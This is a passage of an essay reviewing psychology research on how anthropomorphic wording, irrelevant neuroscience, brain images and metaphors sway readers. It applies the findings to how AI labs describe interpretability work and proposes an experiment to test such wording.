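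Inie and colleagues divided the language into four types. The first three present the product as something that thinks, acts or communicates, respectively, and the fourth consists of biological metaphors such as "neurons" and "synapses". In the biological category, their counts for personal trust add up to 601 of 1,243 choices for the biological description, or 48%, so if anything, people leaned slightly against it.

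When Inie and colleagues combined the two rounds of their survey, the language of thinking was the only kind of anthropomorphic wording that people chose significantly more often than its plain equivalent. Even this preference was probably due to the products being described. In the first round, the language of thinking described recommendation systems and personal assistants, and people preferred it. In the second round, it described tutors and shopping apps, and the preference disappeared. People still tended to prefer the anthropomorphic descriptions of the recommendation systems and assistants, which now used the language of action.

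Inie and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the word "neuron" makes chatbots more appealing, but it has no bearing on whether the word "microscope" makes research more appealing. Saying that a product has "synapses" describes the product itself, while "microscope" describes how well somebody can see inside it.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

An older group of experiments tested whether scientific vocabulary makes an explanation more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings and asked them to rate explanations of each one. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it.

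The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. In some copies of each explanation, Weisberg and colleagues added that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This addition explains nothing, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that such additions mostly translate what the reader already knows into the language of neuroscience.

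Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 people without training, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate good and bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of the bad explanations among the untrained people and the students, but not among the experts. The experts rated the good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

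Later work supports the main finding but suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) registered their plan in advance and collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people online. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with less expertise, but unlike in 2008, it didn't help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. Ratings also differed among the 18 findings being explained about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that used only one or two findings could easily mislead.

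For years, Väth and colleagues asked biology and biochemistry students in a lecture they taught to rate an explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Each student rated one explanation, either good or bad, with or without neuroscience. Over 887 ratings, adding neuroscience lowered the average for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and made little difference to the bad one. The pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

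Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect. The effect was stronger on how satisfying an explanation felt than on how convincing it was or on the verdicts of mock juries. It was also stronger when people could compare versions with and without neuroscience. Readers of a developer's explainer see only one version, so the weaker effect is the relevant one for them.

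The added neuroscience may have this effect because it makes an explanation longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length matters, but that neuroscience also has its own effect. The preference extends beyond neuroscience. According to Väth and colleagues, a follow-up to the 2008 study found that, across several sciences, people prefer explanations that mention smaller parts or a more basic science, even when the addition is logically irrelevant.

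This preference for smaller parts should worry people who write about features and circuits. Suppose someone says that a model refused a request because its refusal features were active. If researchers found those features only by looking for activity that accompanies refusals, the statement just restates the refusal in terms of parts, as the frontal-lobe phrase restates the curse of knowledge. It becomes a real explanation when researchers can add, for example, that suppressing the features makes the model comply, or that another group of features switched them on. Readers without training may find the empty version nearly as satisfying as the full one. This extrapolates from psychology experiments about brains, not language models, but the sentences have the same form.

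Readers' existing opinions may matter more than any of this. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. People judged the same study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and poor when it didn't. If readers of AI explainers behave the same way, a phrase like "Claude's thoughts" could encourage people who already believe in machine minds and irritate people who don't. An experiment that reports only averages, as most of these do, could then find no effect of the wording because the two reactions cancel out.

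### Brain images

In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in *Seeing is believing* that people rated the scientific reasoning in short articles about the brain more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. For years, writers on neuroscience cited the finding as proof that brain scans easily persuade the public.

McCabe and Castel's finding that brain images make articles more persuasive hasn't held up well. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, argued that a brain image may contain relevant information that a bar chart lacks, in which case people are right to find it more persuasive. They also noted that Weisberg and colleagues, whom people often cite as showing that brain images persuade, had tested only words. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other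 studies that failed to replicate the finding. One of the reviews pooled McCabe and Castel's data with ten new experiments that used the same materials, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. Studies of how jurors react to brain images have had mixed results.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe an experiment in which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues showed people explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience text, or with the same text and a brain image. People rated explanations with the text higher than those without it, and adding the image did not raise the ratings further.

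These results count against the worry that the labs' circuit diagrams make any claim more believable. They don't address Roskies' worry that people mistake brain images for photographs, because someone can make that mistake and still not be persuaded. Participants said whether they agreed with an article or how good its reasoning was, but weren't asked what the picture showed.

### Crime as a beast and as a virus

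None of the experiments described above compares one metaphor with another. The best-known experiment that does is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Two versions gave the same statistics, but one called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, and readers of the virus version were more likely to propose looking for causes and reforming society. Most readers cited the statistics as a reason for their answer, and few mentioned the metaphor.

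Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the report without any metaphor, which the original experiments lacked. Without such a version, researchers can't tell from a difference between the beast and virus groups which metaphor changed people's views, or in which direction. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that people had come to see some of the proposed policies differently since the first experiments, and that the effect returned once the analysis accounted for this change.

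The dispute leaves an effect that appears real in some conditions but easily disappears in others. The beast and virus metaphors each suggest a response to crime, and "MRI for AI" similarly suggests screening for a disease and then treating it. When Amodei asks governments for time to get an "AI MRI" working, the metaphor may make his case more persuasive than a plainer term would. Judging by the crime experiments, the shift in readers' views would probably be modest, and many readers would attribute it to the facts.

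### Microscopes, maps and scans

None of these experiments tested the words "microscope", "MRI" or "mapping the mind" as descriptions of AI research. None measured how settled readers thought a finding was, or how much of a model readers thought researchers had mapped. So the experiments don't show whether the labs' metaphors mislead the public on these points or are harmless.

The findings on anthropomorphic verbs may not apply to metaphors such as "map", because readers have fewer prior opinions about what those metaphors describe. Most American adults already have a view on whether AI is good for society, and a few verbs add little to everything else they have read. Hardly anyone outside the field has a view on what share of Claude's concepts researchers have found, so a reader may have only the word "map" to go on. This is a reason to expect the metaphor to have a larger effect, but nobody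 knows whether it does.

Researchers could easily test whether wording changes readers' beliefs about this work, and they could ask questions that have correct answers, unlike questions of opinion about AI and society. They could give two groups the same account of the Golden Gate Bridge work, one under the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* and the other under a plain title about finding some of the concepts in one layer. They could then ask both groups what percentage of the model's concepts Anthropic had found. Anthropic's own rough figures imply 3% or less, so an average answer of 40% would be a factual error. For the later work on circuits, they could ask readers whether the diagrams show Claude itself or an approximation of it, and how likely another team would be to draw the same diagram.

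The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect. For a conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, takes about 400 people per group. Hou and colleagues had about 170 for each version of their language-model articles, enough for a difference of roughly 0.3. With a third group of 400, researchers could keep Anthropic's title and move the sentence about the features being a small subset from the end of the article to the beginning. If that corrected readers' estimates as well as the plain title did, developers could keep their metaphors and move their caveats.
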